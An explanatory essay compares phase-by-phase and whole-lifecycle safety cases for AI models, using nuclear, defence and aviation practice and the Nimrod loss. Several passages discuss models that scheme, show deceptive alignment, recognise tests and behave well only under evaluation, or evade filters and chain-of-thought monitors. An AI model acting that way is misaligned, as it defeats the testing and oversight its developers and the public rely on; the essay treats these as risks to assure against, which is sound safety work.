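# Safety cases for AI models: one argument for each phase, or one for the whole lifecycle

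## What a safety case is, and the phases of a model's life

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Aviation, rail and defence also use safety cases, and since about 2024 AI companies and government institutes have been trying to write them for AI models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which the developer writes the argument, a reviewer looks for flaws in it, and someone with authority, such as a company's board or a regulator, decides. This procedure doesn't settle how much of a model's life one argument should cover. A model goes through training, testing, use inside the company, release and then a long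 period of use by other people, and at each point somebody has to decide whether to go on.

### The parts of a safety case

Much of the writing on safety cases for AI starts from a definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-056. It defines a safety case as an argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe for a given application" and a given environment. Under this definition, a claim that a model is safe must specify how and where the model will be used. For example, a model may be safe enough behind its developer's filters but not as a file that anyone can download.

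ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the Ministry's online safety manual for equipment projects, distinguishes the safety case from the safety case report. The case is the whole body of argument and evidence, and it grows with the project. The report summarises the case at one milestone. This distinction matters when reading AI companies' documents, because a paper released with a new model could summarise a longer case or be the only argument the company has written.

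For AI, Buhl and colleagues insist that the claim be about an outcome, such as a risk being below some figure, rather than a procedure, such as the team having run the best available tests. They also put the burden of proof on the developer, so the reader should assume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. They sketch a case for an AI assistant open to anyone with a free online account. A small case on the same pattern, with invented sub-claims, could look like this. The middle column gives the symbols of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard diagram language for safety cases.

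| Part | Symbol in GSN | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level claim | Goal (rectangle) | Model M, open to anyone with a free account, has less than a 1-in-10-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more |
| Argument | Strategy (parallelogram) | M lacks every capability it would need to cause such an event |
| Sub-claims | Goals (rectangles) | M cannot guide a novice through making a biological weapon; M cannot shut down a power grid; no other route to 1,000 deaths is plausible |
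| Evidence | Solutions (circles) | Results of capability tests; a report from outside red-teamers, who attack the model as an adversary would; a consultation of experts on which capabilities matter |
| Context | Context (rounded box) | How the developer trained M, who has access to it, which safeguards surround it |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | Better prompts and tools will add no more than a year's expected gain in ability, and any further training will stay within a set margin |

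Once M exceeds the margins in the bottom row, the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer their sketch only as an illustration and do not claim it is sound.

GSN began at the University of York in the early 1990s, and its rules are now set by the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association. Solid arrows run from a claim to whatever supports it, and hollow arrows run to its context and assumptions. One rule is that the context of a claim applies to everything beneath it. If the context of the top-level claim is the model that the public will use, then every test report further down has to be about that model too, or someone has to argue that a test of an earlier version still counts. Another rule is that a claim can't support itself, even indirectly. A developer would break this rule by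 arguing that training was safe because later tests would have caught any problem, and also that the tests are trustworthy because training never taught the model to cheat on them. This kind of loop is easy to miss when different teams write the two halves. Even a tidy diagram only shows how the author thinks the argument holds together, and the reader still has to judge whether it does.

If a safety case describes its context vaguely, reviewers can get stuck before they reach the evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people reviewed a public safety case from Google DeepMind, each spending about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind's researchers had argued that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They had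 not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also the tools, memory and guardrails around it, or whether the stated setting, "internal deployment", covered all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. They also did not know whether anyone had used the case to decide on deployment. They wanted DeepMind to state which observations would make the case invalid, since it relied on the model lacking some abilities that AI developers are trying to build.

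### The phases and their decisions

In pre-training, the first phase, the developer trains a new network on an enormous collection of text and other data. This stage often takes the most computing power. Senior management decides whether to start the run and how much to spend on it. There is no model to test at that point, so the developer has to forecast how it will turn out from the design, the data and the results of earlier or smaller models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts AI in this respect with the deterministic systems, built to a specification, for which engineers first devised safety cases. Developers nevertheless make some safety decisions this early. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports evidence that the choice of pre-training data greatly affects what a system can do and what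 it tends to do. A safety argument written before the run can therefore be fairly firm about the data and the precautions around the run, but it can offer little more than a forecast about the finished model.

In post-training, the developer turns the raw network into an assistant or an agent. This usually involves fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good attempts. Research and engineering teams make most of the decisions in this phase. There are many, mostly small, such as which tasks to reward, which refusals to teach, and which checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to carry forward. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, give the example of engineers wondering whether to train a model to refuse questions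 about stealing money from a bank. The engineers could consult a safety case that the company updates throughout development.

The team can now measure the pre-trained network, but the network keeps changing, and those changes matter more than they used to. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 experts, attributes a growing part of recent gains in ability to post-training and to extra computing power during use. A finding that the pre-trained network cannot do something may no longer hold after the weeks of training that follow.

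Most of the evidence in today's safety cases comes from testing. The developer's evaluation teams, sometimes with outside testers, look for dangerous capabilities and bad behaviour and try to break the safeguards. Managers then decide whether the results stay below the thresholds in the company's safety policy and, if not, what further protection the model needs. The developer now knows far more about the model than it did before the training run, but only under test conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. It also reports that it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use.

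Internal deployment begins when the company lets its own staff or automated systems use the model. The company decides which teams get it, what the model may access and who monitors it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) calls external oversight of internal use limited, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of it "appears absent". The stakes can be high, because one of the main internal uses is to help design and train the next model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a company may keep a model in-house for its entire life. If the company writes a safety argument only when it releases a model publicly, it will never write one for such a model.

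When a company releases a model, it decides who can use it and with what safeguards, as well as when to release it. In June 2026, Anthropic released one new language model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. Because the users and safeguards differ, a safety case would need a different top-level claim for each form.

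Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must also approve the assessment. By this stage the developer has its test results and some experience of internal use, but it cannot yet know what large numbers of outside users will try. A developer that releases an open-weight model, publishing its parameters for anyone to download, cannot recall it.

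After release, developers update a model and eventually retire it. Product teams change the model, its instructions and its tools, and incident teams decide what to do when something goes wrong. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues imagine an incident team finding a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, on social media. The team checks whether the safety case from the time of release covered this possibility and whether the existing safeguards are enough. The developer now has records of real use, which were not available in any earlier phase. At retirement, someone has to decide when to withdraw access and what to do with the stored model. The Ministry of Defence treats disposal as a point that needs its own safety case report, but the retirement of AI models has had much less attention than their release.

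In practice, the phases overlap. Developers test checkpoints during training, and staff use models before the public does. Anthropic opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to internal users on February 24, 2026, after an alignment review, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In April, the company published the model's system card, a public report on testing and safety. The card's alignment assessment combined evidence from training and internal use, drawing on a review of the training data and on reports from pilot use and automated monitoring. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* names three more models whose developers seem to have used them in-house before releasing them: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

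### The question

Supporters of both approaches agree that every phase matters and that the decisions fall on different dates. A whole-life case is one safety case that the developer keeps from first design to retirement under a single top-level claim, and it also has reviews and signatures along the way. The disagreement is over whether each phase can have its own claim, evidence and reviewer, or whether the claims depend on each other too much for that. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, leaves room for separate arguments when it describes a safety case as covering "a particular training or deployment context". Feakins and colleagues object to splitting off a "pretraining safety case" because they consider the steps of development too closely related.

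Suppose one reviewer accepts an argument that model M's training run was safe, a second accepts that M failed in tests to help novices make weapons, and a third accepts that the filters on the public service work. It does not yet follow that M is safe to release. The version tested must also be the version behind the filters, or close enough to it, and training must not have taught M to hide its abilities from testers. Neither condition falls wholly within one reviewer's brief. If the authors can write down such conditions as assumptions and give each one to someone able to check it, a set of arguments that each cover one phase may be enough. But if checking an assumption means repeating another reviewer's work, the arguments are separate only in how they are written up.

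Most of the trouble arises at phase boundaries, where a model, or evidence about it, passes from one phase to the next. The model may behave differently in use than in testing, because people ask for things that no tester tried or because the model recognises when it is being tested. The developer may change the model after testing it, so that the evidence is about a version nobody uses. After release, other people may fine-tune the model and remove its refusals or add abilities, when the original argument depended on both staying the same.

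## The arguments for splitting and for a single whole-life case

### Cases built around one decision

Most proposals for narrower safety cases start from a decision, usually whether to release a model, and set out the argument that would justify it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an influential early version, would require the developer to show that the chance of a catastrophe stays below a threshold, for example 0.1%, during a "deployment window", the period in which the system will operate in a stated setting. Extending the window requires a new assessment, just as companies in other industries have to renew their certificates.

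The window limits the period the case covers, but the system inside it can be very large. It includes every running copy of the model, the software around the model and the people who review flagged outputs. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask the developer to divide the system into subsystems, such as an AI agent together with the classifier that monitors it, and to argue that each one is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. Finally, the developer looks for harm that could arise when subsystems interact. The procedure has no similar step for phases, because it concerns one deployment, whether public or internal. Clymer and colleagues mention training only to say that the framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue a training run.

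Buhl and colleagues also use deployment as their main example, and they mention that a safety case could inform the decision to start a training run. But they describe a safety case as a living document and don't oppose whole-life cases. During design, the developer sketches the argument it hopes to make later, uses the sketch to choose safeguards, and keeps records that may serve as evidence. After release, the developer checks its estimates against experience, for instance whether the model refuses harmful requests as often as predicted. Nobody can examine every use of a general-purpose system, so they think developers of more capable models may have to narrow their cases by use, arguing for specific applications instead of general release.

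AISI's position is less clear. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Safety Cases*, set out the institute's approach. Feakins and colleagues report that this approach divides safety cases into components such as a "pretraining safety case", which fits the institute's earlier definition, under which a case may cover a training context alone. But three of the 2025 *Safety Cases* paper's four authors also wrote the blog post, described in the previous section, in which engineers consult a safety case that evolves throughout development. They may well see a pretraining case as one part of a larger document.

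### Reasons to split

The simplest reason to split the safety case is that someone has to approve a training run before there is a model to test. Belfield (2024) suggests in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that regulators could come to require a structured case that the run itself is acceptably safe. The company would submit evidence of the abilities and risks it expects, details of its information security, and its plans for testing. Eventually the largest runs might need regulators' approval in advance, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments do. Regulators would make a second decision before release, using independent test results. Belfield wants them involved this early because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then someone may be able to steal it.

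A safety case for a training run needs a top-level claim that the company can support before the run starts. The company could claim that it can keep any model the run produces secure and that nobody will use the model until the company has tested it. A reviewer could examine that claim, whereas the company can't yet show that the model will be safe for the public. But a whole-life case also has to begin before the run, and whoever approves the run can judge only the part that exists by then. Older industries with whole-life cases handle this by issuing versions at milestones. So the developer needs an argument ready on several dates, but those arguments could still support the same top-level claim.

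Another reason to split is that different phases need different expertise. Belfield's pre-run case needs people who know information security and can judge forecasts of a model's abilities. A release case might need biologists, specialists in cyberattacks and people who are good at writing jailbreaks. The six outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case, described in the previous section, together spent nearly 80 working days on one type of risk from one model, so nobody could review every risk from design to retirement alone. Expertise and workload are good reasons to divide the reviewing, though a company can also do that within one case by giving different chapters to different people.

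Length is another reason to split the case. In *Zen and safety cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) looks back on the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. He had investigated the loss of one in Afghanistan in 2006. The safety case contained a great deal of paperwork to show that the aircraft was safe, but it missed obvious risks. Among its faults he lists bureaucratic length, obscure language and attention to detail at the expense of the whole. A whole-life case for an AI model could easily have the same faults. A reviewer can read a short argument about one phase from beginning to end and will probably find more of its mistakes. However, authors can also shorten an argument by moving the difficult questions into its assumptions, which leaves somebody else to answer them.

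### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan come from safety assurance, the branch of engineering that produced safety cases. Habli also co-wrote *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), which describes safety cases as covering development, deployment, maintenance and decommissioning. Feakins and colleagues object to the reasoning that a focus on deployment alone encourages, in which a developer tests the finished model, finds nothing alarming and concludes that it is safe to release. In their view, a system is safe because its developers made careful decisions before and during development and kept making them after release. They think that looking at one stage in isolation hides how much the stages depend on each other.

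Supporters of a single whole-life case compare AI models with aircraft engines. Passengers rely on a long series of design decisions that reduced the chance of physical harm, and tests, such as those for bird strikes, are only one step among many. The equivalent decisions for an AI model would include which data to leave out of pre-training, how to train the model afterwards, and whether to try a new architecture.

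The comparison describes aviation fairly but only partly applies to AI. AI developers often don't know what a training decision does to a model, whereas an engineer who thickens a fan blade knows roughly what that does to the engine. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that filtering the training data may reliably keep a model ignorant of complex subjects in science and engineering but doesn't reliably remove simpler tendencies such as toxic language. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for an engine. Feakins and colleagues concede that they expect many of their own field's mathematical methods to work poorly on systems this complex and unpredictable.

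A weakness of tests supports the argument for a single whole-life case. A model that behaves well in a thousand tests may have no harmful aims, or it may recognise tests and behave well only in them. Another thousand tests of the same sort wouldn't separate the two possibilities. Training records might, for example if they show that the scoring system rewarded good behaviour only where it could be observed. Buhl and colleagues similarly write that if systems start to adjust their behaviour to pass evaluations, safety cases may have to draw on the training process or on what goes on inside the model. A release case would then need evidence from training even if nobody had planned a whole-life case.

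An early start also leaves more options. Safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard in the design, then to add guards, and only then to rely on warnings and instructions, because guards can fail and people ignore instructions. Ziosi and colleagues apply this order to AI and treat changes to the training data as the closest thing to safe design. A company that writes its first safety argument shortly before release has mostly guards and instructions left, unless it is willing to retrain the model. Buhl and colleagues agree that safety should be built into the design rather than added at the end.

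### What falls between separate arguments

Feakins and colleagues don't list the ways a set of separate cases could fail, but some are easy to construct. One early decision they give as an example is whether to adopt an architecture that performs better but reasons in a form people can't read. A reviewer of a pretraining case, asked only whether the run is safe, might see no reason to object. Months later, the release team may want to argue that monitors can catch bad behaviour by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The earlier decision has removed that evidence, and no reviewer of the run was responsible for preserving it.

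Other gaps come from assumptions that two teams share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trained model still answers 1 in 100 disguised requests for help with a weapon, and that the filter on the public service misses 1 in 100 of the same requests. If the two failures are independent, 1 request in 10,000 gets through, but if the same disguises work on both, the figure is close to 1 in 100. The training team can vouch for the model's failure rate and the deployment team for the filter's, but neither has to check whether the failures are independent unless somebody assigns that check.

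In safety engineering, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the risk that remains after each measure or to spend more on reducing it. Feakins and colleagues work through an example in which developers can't remove all dangerous chemical and biological knowledge from the pre-training data, so they train the model on human ratings to discourage harmful answers. This works imperfectly, so they also train the model to reason about safety rules before it responds. The risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including any tendency to flatter users, which training on human ratings can increase. Because each measure addresses risk left by the one before it, a reviewer who saw only one couldn't tell whether the measures were good enough together.

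Even when every separate argument is sound, the risks add up. If a company ran 20 deployment windows, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 2%. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects each safety case to cover one system for a limited time, so he says the company would also have to argue that its total risk over its lifetime is low enough. A whole-life case covers the total for only one model, so a company that builds ten models still has to add up the risks from ten cases. Greenblatt would prefer a limit on risk across the whole industry.

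A decision-maker who receives a narrow case can at least look for what it leaves out. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes questions for decision-makers, including what outcome would make the decision right according to the safety case but wrong under a broader one. Someone approving a release based on the filter's test results might answer that the filter worked as described, but the model had learned to phrase its answers so that the filter missed them. If that is plausible, the approval also needs evidence from training.

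### One diagram with three branches

Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with an argument in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top-level claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in a stated operational context. Below that claim are two hazards, hazardous output about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. They divide the argument about each hazard into controls during development, at deployment and after deployment. The evidence includes filtered pre-training data, identity checks on users and monitoring of the model's outputs.

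The whole-life case by Feakins and colleagues also splits by phase. Its six claims fit in a grid with the two hazards as rows and the three phases as columns. Feakins and colleagues group the claims by row, following each hazard through the model's life. Writing a separate case for each phase groups them by column, so that each case covers every hazard at one stage. Both approaches can use the same claims. Feakins and colleagues say that a pretraining safety case would "necessarily" split up the evaluation of the system, but their diagram suggests that this depends on whether anyone combines the results afterwards.

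They add a common top-level claim, which makes it possible to review all six claims together. A reviewer who follows one hazard through all three phases is well placed to notice that two controls share a weakness, but the diagram doesn't guarantee that anyone will. It has a marker for confidence that the list of hazards is complete, but no claim that the controls in different phases work together. The figures in its evidence are also placeholders, such as an "X%" fall in harmful outputs, so nobody has yet shown that the argument holds for a real model. To close the gaps described above, an author would have to add claims about the links between phases and name someone to check them. The rules for joining separate arguments serve the same purpose.

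A single top-level claim for the whole lifecycle is hard to write. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list how to specify the top-level claim as an open question. A claim about the public service doesn't cover theft during training, and a claim about the training run covers little of the risk to the public. A whole-life claim would probably have to be about the company's conduct as well as the model, for instance that developing, using and releasing model M will not lead to a catastrophe in the settings listed. It would also need a rule for combining risks of different kinds. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' safety frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time and leave the total implicit. They write that it isn't even clear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

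The two sides also disagree about what belongs in the argument. According to Feakins and colleagues, Hilton and colleagues imply that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture are relevant only to systems of low capability. Feakins and colleagues think the reverse may be true, since a more capable and less transparent system depends more on the people handling it. Evidence about an organisation doesn't belong to any one phase. For example, whether staff can report problems without fear affects the training run as much as the response to an incident after release. Developers would have to repeat such evidence in each phase's argument or leave it out, but in a whole-life case they could state it once and keep it up to date.

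### Whether a safety case is the right tool

Greenblatt doubts that companies should put their main effort into safety cases of either kind. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), he proposes that they publish risk reports instead. A risk report would collect the evidence about current and near-future catastrophic risk at a company, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees, and places where the evidence is too thin to rule a risk out. It wouldn't have to include a conclusion about how large the risk is. Outside experts without a financial interest would review it and comment on anything the company had removed before publication. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports.

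His main worry is that researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons to believe it, especially if they expect the company to go ahead whatever they find. He also thinks companies are unlikely to produce good safety cases for very powerful systems. If a company builds an AI that outperforms top human experts within four years, he gives it less than a 20% chance of making a case that meets a very strict standard, such as a 0.25% lifetime risk of existential catastrophe. He estimates that even if unusually favourable evidence brought the probability of scheming down to 3%, the company would still need further evidence favouring safety by about 13 to 1.

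A risk report also avoids part of the dispute about phases, because it describes a company at a given date. A single report could cover one model in training, another in internal use and a third on the market. A commenter on Greenblatt's post noted that safety cases will probably be tied to new releases, whereas risk reports need not be. That is an advantage for models that a company never releases. But a manager who has to approve a training run needs an answer about that run, which a description of the company's overall risk may not supply.

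Greenblatt acknowledges the objection that a company should have to show its model is safe before it proceeds. If it only has to report evidence, "we found no compelling evidence of danger" can sound like permission to go ahead, even when the company hasn't looked very hard. He agrees that the burden of proof should lie with developers, but argues that demanding safety cases will mostly produce bad ones and that a failed case won't be enough to stop a company. He still wants companies to say when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety, and he suggests that a risk report might include a safety case along with criticism of it.

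Feakins and colleagues reply that they also reject the kind of safety case Greenblatt criticises. A proper case, they say, collects evidence about risk throughout development, which is what he wants companies to do. They connect his complaint to an old worry in their field about "paper safety", where a safety case merely confirms what everyone had already decided. This is a good answer to the charge that safety cases distract from gathering evidence, but a weaker one to the charge about motives, because whoever writes a whole-life case is still arguing for safety on behalf of a company that wants to go ahead, and does so over a longer period.

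The Nimrod case supports both Feakins and colleagues and Greenblatt to some extent. Haddon-Cave complains of "archaeological" exercises in documentation and of authors who assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Feakins and colleagues would expect the first fault in a case written long after the design decisions, and the second is the bias that Greenblatt fears. Haddon-Cave's inquiry recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to focus attention on what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that authorities including the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. Clymer and colleagues would use both, with a risk case arguing against the system and a safety case arguing for it, as in a trial. This addresses the problem of motives more directly than a longer safety case does, provided the people writing the risk case don't answer to the team that wants to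 release the model.

Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether safety cases suit frontier AI at all. Engineers designed the method for mature technology, and it loses value when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. No safety case can rule out a danger that nobody has thought of, so relying on one may create a false sense of safety, above all about rare but severe failures. This warning applies to both whole-life and narrow cases. A whole-life case makes a broader claim, so an unknown danger could make it false in more ways. Each narrow case claims less, but a board that receives three approved ones may infer a broader assurance than any of them gives.

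Neither form has much effect if a company can proceed after failing to make its case. Feakins and colleagues point out that other industries have rules that support the use of safety cases. Britain's offshore energy operators, for example, have to produce them under regulations from 1992. Feakins and colleagues see no equivalent standards for frontier AI yet and call for research on them.

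## How nuclear power, defence and aviation divide a safety case over time

In British nuclear power and defence, a project produces a new safety report and seeks approval at each stage. All the reports belong to one safety case, which covers the system's whole life and is maintained until the system is gone. These industries have largely avoided choosing between one argument for each phase and one for the whole lifecycle, the choice that divides writers on AI. They rely on rules about what each report carries over from the last and leaves for the next.

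### A nuclear plant, stage by stage

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates Britain's nuclear sites. Under its Licence Condition 14, an operator must have arrangements for producing safety cases that cover design, construction, manufacture, commissioning, operation and decommissioning. ONR's *Safety cases* (2026), a guide for its inspectors, uses "safety case" for both the complete documentation and any part of it that an operator submits, so a pre-construction safety case is part of the plant's safety case. The guide lists typical stages, which operators may combine or subdivide.

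| Stage | Usual name | What the operator must show |
|---|---|---|
| Early design | Preliminary safety report | What the main hazards are over the plant's whole life, what the safety criteria are, and why a plant of this design should be able to meet them |
| Before construction | Pre-construction safety case | The detailed design meets the safety objectives and the plant will be capable of safe operation; what confirmatory work remains |
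| Before operation | Pre-commissioning and pre-operational safety cases | The plant as built meets the criteria, its safety systems work, and earlier assumptions still hold |
| Operation | Station or facility safety case | Risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and which limits, maintenance and training keep them there |
| After shutdown | Post-operational safety case | The plant will stay safe until dismantling starts |
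| Decommissioning | Decommissioning safety case | Each dismantling task is safe, and which old or new equipment keeps it so |
| Site clearance | Post-decommissioning safety case | The remaining risks are low enough for the licence to end |

The operator should have an adequate case for a stage before starting it. Before construction, for example, ONR wants to be confident that the building will perform its safety functions and that the layout doesn't rule out safe operation, since either fault would be very hard to correct after construction. ONR may also set hold points, where work stops until ONR is satisfied. The reports are therefore due just before the risk changes. Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk, needed a separate report before it first loaded fuel, before it first generated power, and before it supplied the national grid.

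ONR describes an early safety case as mostly a statement of intent, claims and principles, and expects full arguments and evidence only for operation. But an early case must still record any assumption or constraint that will matter at a later stage, and include at least an outline strategy for decommissioning the plant. If an issue is still open at the end of a stage, the operator must settle it or justify going ahead with a plan to resolve it. When responsibility for the case moves, for instance from a project team to the people who run the plant, ONR expects a formal process for handing it over and accepting it.

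Once the plant is running, the operator reviews the whole case at least every ten years, unless it can justify a longer gap. The review compares the plant with current standards, checks the condition of the equipment and considers the plant's remaining life. If the review can't support operation for another full period, the operator needs an adequate case for the time being and a strategy for reaching a safe shutdown. Operators may spread the work out by reviewing one topic at a time, but ONR still expects a report every ten years that combines the findings.

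Nuclear operators also divide cases by place. A site with several facilities may have a case for each, plus a site-wide case that combines their claims and identifies shared dependencies, such as a common power supply. The site-wide case can also cover safety culture and staffing. ONR requires the interfaces to be clear and the documents to show that the whole site is safe, but it doesn't require an overarching document.

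### Early versions and whole-life contracts in defence

*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes three versions of a safety case, taken from a 1997 defence standard on software. Engineers issue the preliminary version once they have defined and reviewed the system's requirements. They issue the interim version after the initial design and first validation work, and the operational version, with complete evidence, just before the system enters service. All three can use the same headings. Under "safety analysis", for example, the preliminary version sets out the planned tests and the operational version gives their results.

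Kelly's example of starting too late is the Alpha Reduction Plant at Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England. The company designed the plant more or less independently of its safety case. The safety department then found hazards in the design so serious that nobody could write a convincing case. An expensive redesign ran into further problems. The designers did not reach an acceptable plant until the third redesign, when they treated the safety case as part of the requirements. Kelly adds that engineers who write the case at the end have to defend the design they are given, and may have forgotten why they made a decision.

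Even a preliminary case can set numerical safety targets. In *Building a Preliminary Safety Case*, Kelly, Bate and colleagues worked through an example for a new type of electronic controller for aircraft engines. The industry's target was that engine failures should cause the loss of an aircraft no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. They allotted the control system a tenth of that, one failure in a million hours, and planned the evidence that would show it met this limit. Part of the evidence was that similar engines had used the same basic timing requirements safely for more than ten million hours. They could set a figure this early because engine makers already know the main hazards, such as a thrust reverser deploying in mid-flight.

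The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the current issue of Defence Standard 00-056, requires a contractor developing a safety case to address the system's full life, from concept to disposal. A contractor hired for only one phase may still have to analyse the others. The contractor delivers its reports in increments, and the early ones need only show intent and progress. The ministry recommends a single safety case "where possible", noting that one case may be simpler to understand but may also grow too large to understand.

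According to ASEMS, a safety case report can be approved or authorised, but the body of evidence behind it cannot. A major project typically issues reports at ten points, and different bodies can stop it at different stages. Trials authorities, for instance, can block a trial, while others can block entry into service. A project with gaps in its evidence may still pass a milestone by attaching caveats, such as a limit on how troops may use the equipment. The official in charge then has to consider how to enforce each caveat and whether several together could make the system less safe. If an AI model had a separate argument for each phase, someone would need to consider the same questions about the arguments' assumptions.

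Defence also allows a separate safety case once equipment reaches its users. The people who operate it draw on the safety case from its acquisition, and may write their own operating case where their circumstances differ. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* recommends keeping operational and design arguments apart so that operators see only what concerns them, provided the connection between the two is documented. Under a similar rule in the ministry's standard, contractors whose systems interface each record what they assume about the other system and what others may assume about their own. Modular GSN, an extension of the notation, turns such records into contracts between arguments.

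### AMLAS: six arguments for one trained component

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the nearest thing in this tradition to a staged safety case for a trained model. Hawkins, Paterson, Habli and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021. Habli, with Feakins and Morgan, also objects to splitting up AI safety cases. The method has six stages, each with its own argument in GSN. The table uses the example of a component that detects pedestrians for a self-driving car.

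| Stage | Work in the example | What the argument has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Take a requirement from the car's safety analysis, such as detecting people on or near a crossing from 50 metres away | The component meets the safety requirements allotted to it, on the roads specified |
| Requirements | Turn this into measurable targets, such as a maximum error in position across a range of lighting | The targets capture the original requirement |
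| Data management | Collect separate sets of images for development, internal testing and verification | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for the targets |
| Model learning | Train several models and choose one | The training method was suitable, and the chosen model meets the targets on internal test data |
| Model verification | Have people independent of the developers test the model on images the developers haven't seen | The model also meets the targets on new data |
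| Model deployment | Install the model in the car, test it there and log its errors | The component still meets its requirements in the car, and the car can cope when it makes a mistake |

The scoping argument contains the top-level claim, and the other five arguments support it. The list of targets from the requirements stage links them, because the people who collect data, train the model and verify it all work to that list. A reviewer can therefore check one stage without redoing another. If verification fails, the team goes back to the data or the training and revises the arguments for those stages too. So for a component like this, arguments for separate phases can form a single case.

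AMLAS can be used only after someone has analysed the whole system, such as a car, decided what could go wrong and given the component its share of the requirements. It is also aimed mainly at models that learn from labelled examples (supervised learning) and finish learning before they enter service. A frontier model isn't built as a component of one defined system. Its developers can't list targets for every use, and without a defined use they can't say whether the training data are complete. A hospital that used such a model only to sort referral letters could write a good scoping argument and set sensible targets, but it would still need evidence about data and training that only the developer has.

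### Nimrod: a single case that failed

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that fuel had probably reached a hot-air duct, and traced the danger to three design decisions about ten years apart. The original duct dated from about 1969. Around 1979 engineers added a cooling pack that used the same hot-air system, so parts of the ducting stayed hot for much longer in flight. In 1989 the RAF made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature, which created a new way for fuel to escape near the duct.

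The inquiry found that these decisions had together created a serious fire hazard, which went unnoticed through years of modification. Writing a safety case for the whole aircraft was a chance to find it. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and a Ministry of Defence project team wrote one between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the result "lamentable". BAE Systems had handed over its part with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified. The ministry's team then had to settle the outstanding hazards, and it classed the risk from the hot duct as tolerable.

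Splitting the work over time helped to create the hazard, but the single safety case failed too. Supporters of whole-life cases can fairly reply that Nimrod never had one, because work on its case started more than 30 years after the aircraft was designed. The late start explains some of the difficulty, but not the handover, in which one organisation passed on unresolved hazards and another resolved them badly. A case begun on the first day of design could fail in the same way, which is presumably why nuclear operators have to account for open issues at every stage.

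The people most likely to notice the danger also had little to do with the case. According to ONR's guide for nuclear inspectors, which reprints the inquiry's criticisms, operators at the Nimrod's base didn't know the original safety case existed. The full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

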